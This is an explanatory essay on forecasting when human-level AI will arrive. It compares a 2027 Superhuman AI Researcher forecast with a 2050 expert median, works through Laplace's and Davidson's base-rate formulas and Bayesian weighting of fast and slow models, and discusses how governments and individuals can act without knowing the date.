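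Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower figure is the fair comparison with March, but the 37-point gap shows that some of the model's apparent failings came from the software around it.

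Anyone who had taken the launch scores as a sign that these abilities were decades away would have been wrong within about a year on all three tests. But high scores don't prove that the systems have the general ability. Mitchell borrows computer scientist Drew McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics" for naming a program or a test after the skill that researchers hope it captures. Yudkowsky similarly argued that Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. ARC Prize itself says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

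These three tests are also a biased sample of failings, because a computer can score them all, and research judgement and housework are harder to train for.

### When a failing is evidence of distance

In 2022 Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* described the newest systems as "still stymied by the same old problems". That may still be true, but METR's time horizon has since grown from a few minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours. AI was unreliable at both ends of that range, so we can't use its unreliability to judge how far off human-level AI is.

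A failing is better evidence that human-level AI is far off when somebody can explain why present methods won't fix it. The lack of continual learning may be such a failing. A standard language model stops learning when its training ends, and what it seems to remember afterwards comes from notes that other software feeds back to it. More training doesn't obviously change that. But anyone who relies on this explanation should test it by naming a job that AI with good notes won't be able to do in two years.

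Lack of progress despite great effort is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's theory. Showing it requires measurements taken some years apart, which METR doesn't yet have for its judgement tasks. Self-driving cars have a longer record. Companies missed their target of 2020 and LeCun's complaint still applies, though METR has found exponential growth in that field too.

The answer also depends on the threshold for human-level AI. If no robot can put away the dishes, HLMI as AI Impacts defines it hasn't arrived, but a company could still have a Superhuman AI Researcher and use it to work on the robot.

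## How should a claim about timing be weighed?

Forecasts of human-level AI often reach the public as a year and little else. Two of the claims made in 2026 look incompatible: that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and that AGI has a median date of 2050. A reader can find out how far they really disagree, and how much to trust each, by asking seven questions in order:

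1. What has to exist on that date, and who could check?
2. What does the forecast assume?
3. How much probability falls well before and well after the quoted year?
4. How did the forecaster get the date, and which step is weakest?
5. How have the same forecaster's earlier predictions turned out?
6. What does the forecaster stand to gain from the answer?
7. Does the estimate use evidence that other estimates haven't already used?

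The threshold comes first because nobody can score a forecast without one. A usable threshold needs as much detail as Muehlhauser's, which required a machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He would change these numbers to suit the purpose. Someone interested in jobs might ask about 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask only about a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and accept any cost.

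Company forecasts often lack the detail needed to test them. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher restated this forecast in more testable terms and doubted that it would come true.

### A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

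Lifland and colleagues define SAR clearly, but only an AI company could check it, because the test is which researchers the company would rather keep. They also state their main condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They are less clear about the range of possible dates. "Likely" in 2027 means better than even odds, but it doesn't show how much probability they leave for the 2030s. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top experts at virtually every task, arrives before 2028, so even the highest figure leaves a 35% chance that it doesn't.

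The weakest step in their method is the claim that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, since Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" has been one of the more accurate forecasts of recent years, but its dates have moved a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's dates moved earlier again in November. Sarma and colleagues call such revisions healthy, and forecasters should respond to evidence, but if one new input can move a date by years, the next one might too.

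Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and an early date strengthens their case. They could still be right, and a false alarm would damage their reputation. An interested party can also influence the measurements behind a forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

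The claim is weakest on independence. Cotra also thinks progress could be very fast, but her analysis uses the same METR study, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft. thezvi notes that the study moved many people's dates earlier. He found their surprise odd, because the companies had been reporting rapid acceleration. One of the surprised forecasters, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The study is a good reason to raise the probability of SAR in 2027, but the forecasters' agreement adds little because they are responding to the same evidence.

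### A median of 2050 for AGI

The date of 2050 comes from the experts on the LEAP panel. It covers mainly non-physical work, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and depends on most panellists agreeing that AGI has arrived.

A SAR in 2027 wouldn't contradict this forecast if the automated researchers then needed 23 years to master everyone else's work. Lifland and colleagues expect a much shorter wait, so the two groups disagree about the speed of takeoff as well as the next year or so.

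The same median is compatible with either a 2% or a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. Muehlhauser thought only very wide ranges were justified. In 2016, his own 70% interval for human-level machine intelligence ran from 2026 to 2136.

The panel relies on judgement, so its weakest premise is hard to find. Two experts can give the same year for opposite reasons, and a critic can't replace a faulty input the way critics did with Cotra's bio anchors. The experts have mostly underestimated AI on recent benchmarks, and they gave the 2050 date in April and May, before METR's study. But no single panellist can shift the median of a large group much.

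The panel's superforecasters gave 2047, but this doesn't independently confirm the 2050 date, because they had much the same information. Muehlhauser suspected a similar problem in 2016, when expert opinion agreed closely with simple projections of computing power that many of the experts had probably known for years. The 2050 date is therefore a fair summary of what informed people thought last spring, but weaker evidence about AI itself.

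### A base rate that ignores present systems

A forecaster can also start from only the record of past failures to build human-level AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then uses the share of successes as the probability that the next trial succeeds.

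The field of AI began in 1956, and by the end of 2026 it will have gone 70 years without producing AGI. If each year counts as one trial, then

chance of AGI in 2027 = 1/(70 + 2) ≈ 1.4%

Each further failure lowers the next year's chance slightly. Over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 the chances combine to

1 − 71/95 ≈ 25%

Under the rule, the probability doesn't reach 50% until 2097. In general, the rule puts the median date about as far in the future as the search has already lasted.

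Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to improve on Laplace's rule. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much research had been done and that AGI still didn't exist. Under the rule, that person would have started with a 50% probability of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Those probabilities are implausibly high for an ambitious research project. They also depend on the length of each trial, and switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

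Davidson's remedy was to choose a lower chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1/m, and we keep Laplace's single imaginary success, then after N years of failure

chance next year = 1/(m + N)

chance within k years = k/(m − 1 + N + k)

Laplace's rule is the case in which m = 2. Davidson preferred an m between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value. The formula gives these chances of AGI by 2050, for three possible starting dates:

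| Counting failures from | m = 2 (Laplace) | m = 100 | m = 300 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 (the Industrial Revolution) | 10% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 1956 (the Dartmouth workshop) | 25% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 2000 (computers approach the brain's power) | 47% | 16% | 7% | 2% |

A common objection is that the starting date is arbitrary. This is a serious problem for Laplace's rule, which gives a 2050 figure anywhere from 10% to 47% depending on the date chosen. It hardly matters at Davidson's central value, where the figure stays between 4% and 7%.

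Choosing m is more troublesome because it requires a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to AGI to learn from. One of Davidson's classes was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven advances, which had taken a median of 75 years, but all eleven had been completed, so the list can't show how often such efforts fail. Another class was inventions that transformed work and society, which are much rarer. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. A commenter on LessWrong's *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines* called the method useless and thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability.

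Davidson also counted trials by the growth of research and of computing power. Both grow quickly, so a decade contains more trials than when he counted years. At his central value, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He gave each method a 30% weight and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he got about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

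A long record of failure proves little: at Davidson's central value, 70 years without AGI lower its yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who gives AGI almost no chance by 2050 therefore needs a better reason than that it hasn't happened yet. These figures shouldn't be used as a final forecast, though, because they leave out how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving.

The base rate also determines how much evidence an early date needs. TED-AI is close to what Davidson means by AGI. Moving from 1 in 72 to even odds for 2027 requires evidence that is 71 times as likely if AGI arrives that year as if it doesn't. Starting from 1 in 370, the evidence has to be 369 times as likely. Today's systems provide some of that evidence, since an AI that writes most of its developer's code would have been very surprising in almost any of the 70 years.

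### Combining two models

Most people who follow AI can see some merit in both a fast and a slow account of its progress. They don't have to choose one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast model gives human-level AI an 80% chance by 2030 and a slow model gives it 10%. A forecaster who puts a weight of 20% on the fast model and 80% on the slow one gets

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Now some evidence appears that the fast model had made four times as likely as the slow one did, say 40% against 10%. The odds between the models were 20 to 80. Multiplying the fast model's side by four makes them 80 to 80, so each now has a weight of 50%, and the forecast becomes

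0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

The forecast nearly doubled, although neither model changed.

Changing the models would have mattered less. With the original weights, lowering the fast model's figure from 80% to 70% reduces the forecast from 24% to 22%. Halving the slow model's figure instead reduces the forecast to 20%. But someone who accepts both models and reverses the weights gets 66%. Two people can therefore argue about the details of a model when they really disagree about how far to trust it. Muehlhauser noticed something similar in conversation, where people rarely changed their overall date even when he seemed to change their minds about one part of their reasoning.

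New evidence should bring such people closer together, provided they agree on what each model predicted:

| | At first | After one such piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 20% on the fast model | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| Starts with 80% on the fast model | 66% | 76% | 79% |

People may disagree about how likely the evidence is under each model. Someone who thinks Anthropic's acceleration was a late benefit from reinforcement learning would find it about as likely under the slow model as under the fast one. She would take METR's study into account and still stay at 24%. Persuading her would require an observation that is unlikely under the slow model, such as a pace that keeps increasing.

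The second piece of evidence in the table must also be independent of the first. If a forecaster starting at 24% read METR's study and two essays about it, and counted them as three pieces of evidence, she would reach 76% when she should have stopped at 45%.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

Two Princeton computer scientists think governments should disregard one important kind of AI forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to ban the open release of AI models, for instance, it must be able to explain the probability behind the ban. They see three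 ways to justify a probability and think that all three fail here:

- Past cases. Insurers can predict car accidents from earlier accidents, but nothing resembles extinction by AI.
- Theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand how the size of an asteroid relates to how often one strikes. No comparable theory covers AI.
- Personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

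They argue that a good track record can't justify the third method, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. By one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better.

Only some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to forecasts of dates. The lack of close precedents applies, as Davidson's trouble with reference classes shows, and so does the lack of a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite guesses about the brain's computing power as an example of weak assumptions. The problem of rare events mostly doesn't apply, since a 24% or 45% chance by 2030 is far from one in a million. They accept forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, where a forecaster can build up a record, but object that AGI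 forecasts are ambiguous. For example, they agreed with Metaculus users, who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. But the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought parity in that sense meant little for policy.

The essay concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader objected in a comment that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the authors can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high.

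The reply is even stronger for dates. A government that puts off training people to test AI systems until AGI looks close is assuming that it will have enough warning. It is relying on a forecast of a late date, which has no better precedents or theory behind it than a forecast of an early one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for bans, but it doesn't apply to hiring experts or building laboratories, which restrict nobody. Their demand for an explanation is still a good test, though METR's estimate of AI's share in Anthropic's acceleration doesn't yet pass it.

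### Deciding without a date

A decision often depends on one part of the forecast, and it may not be the median. Suppose a government can prepare for human-level AI now at a cost of 10. If AI arrives by 2030 and the government hasn't prepared, it loses 200. If AI arrives later, there will be time to prepare then, and the early spending is wasted. Preparing now is worthwhile if

probability by 2030 × 200 > 10

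or whenever that probability is above 5%. Whether the median is 2040 or 2070 makes no difference. Ada and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters who both named 2045, would advise the government differently. Ben gives a 10% chance by 2030 and would pay. Ada, who gives only 10% by 2040, would presumably put the chance by 2030 below 5% and wait.

This reasoning can be abused. Sarma and colleagues warn that almost any precaution looks worthwhile if one imagines a large enough disaster, and that the drawbacks of precaution are easy to overlook. Regulation can favour big companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions it stops researchers from pursuing. If preparing cost 60 instead of 10, the break-even probability would be 30%. The forecaster in the earlier example would then oppose preparing at 24% and support it at 45%, so the weights on the two models matter a great deal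 for expensive measures.

Their advice is to begin with measures that are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. A government will need people who understand AI, laboratories that can test it and ways to coordinate with other countries in either case. For other measures, they suggest different signals:

| Kind of policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security, such as protection against AI-designed pathogens | When a model shows the ability in tests, before its release; assume the earlier of the plausible dates |
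| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When job losses and wage changes appear, using systems built in advance |

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide beforehand what would make them reconsider. Their examples include an AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Neither seems remote now that the best models can reportedly complete tasks of about a working week and Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of the company's research. But Sarma and colleagues don't want such signals to trigger automatic responses, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed.

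The difference between 2027 and 2030 seems to matter for anything that takes three years to build, though Sarma and colleagues say it has little practical importance. They acknowledge that setting up better unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation, and that many preparations wouldn't be ready under the shortest forecasts. A government that takes 2027 seriously should therefore start with what it can finish in months, such as arranging access to test AI companies' unreleased models, and begin the slower work at the same time.

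Individuals can also look for plans that work whether AI arrives early or late. A thirty-year-old who stops saving for a pension because of a 2027 forecast may be poor at seventy if the forecast is wrong. She could instead keep saving and choose a one-year training course over a six-year one, which would hurt her much less than losing her pension savings if AI arrived late.
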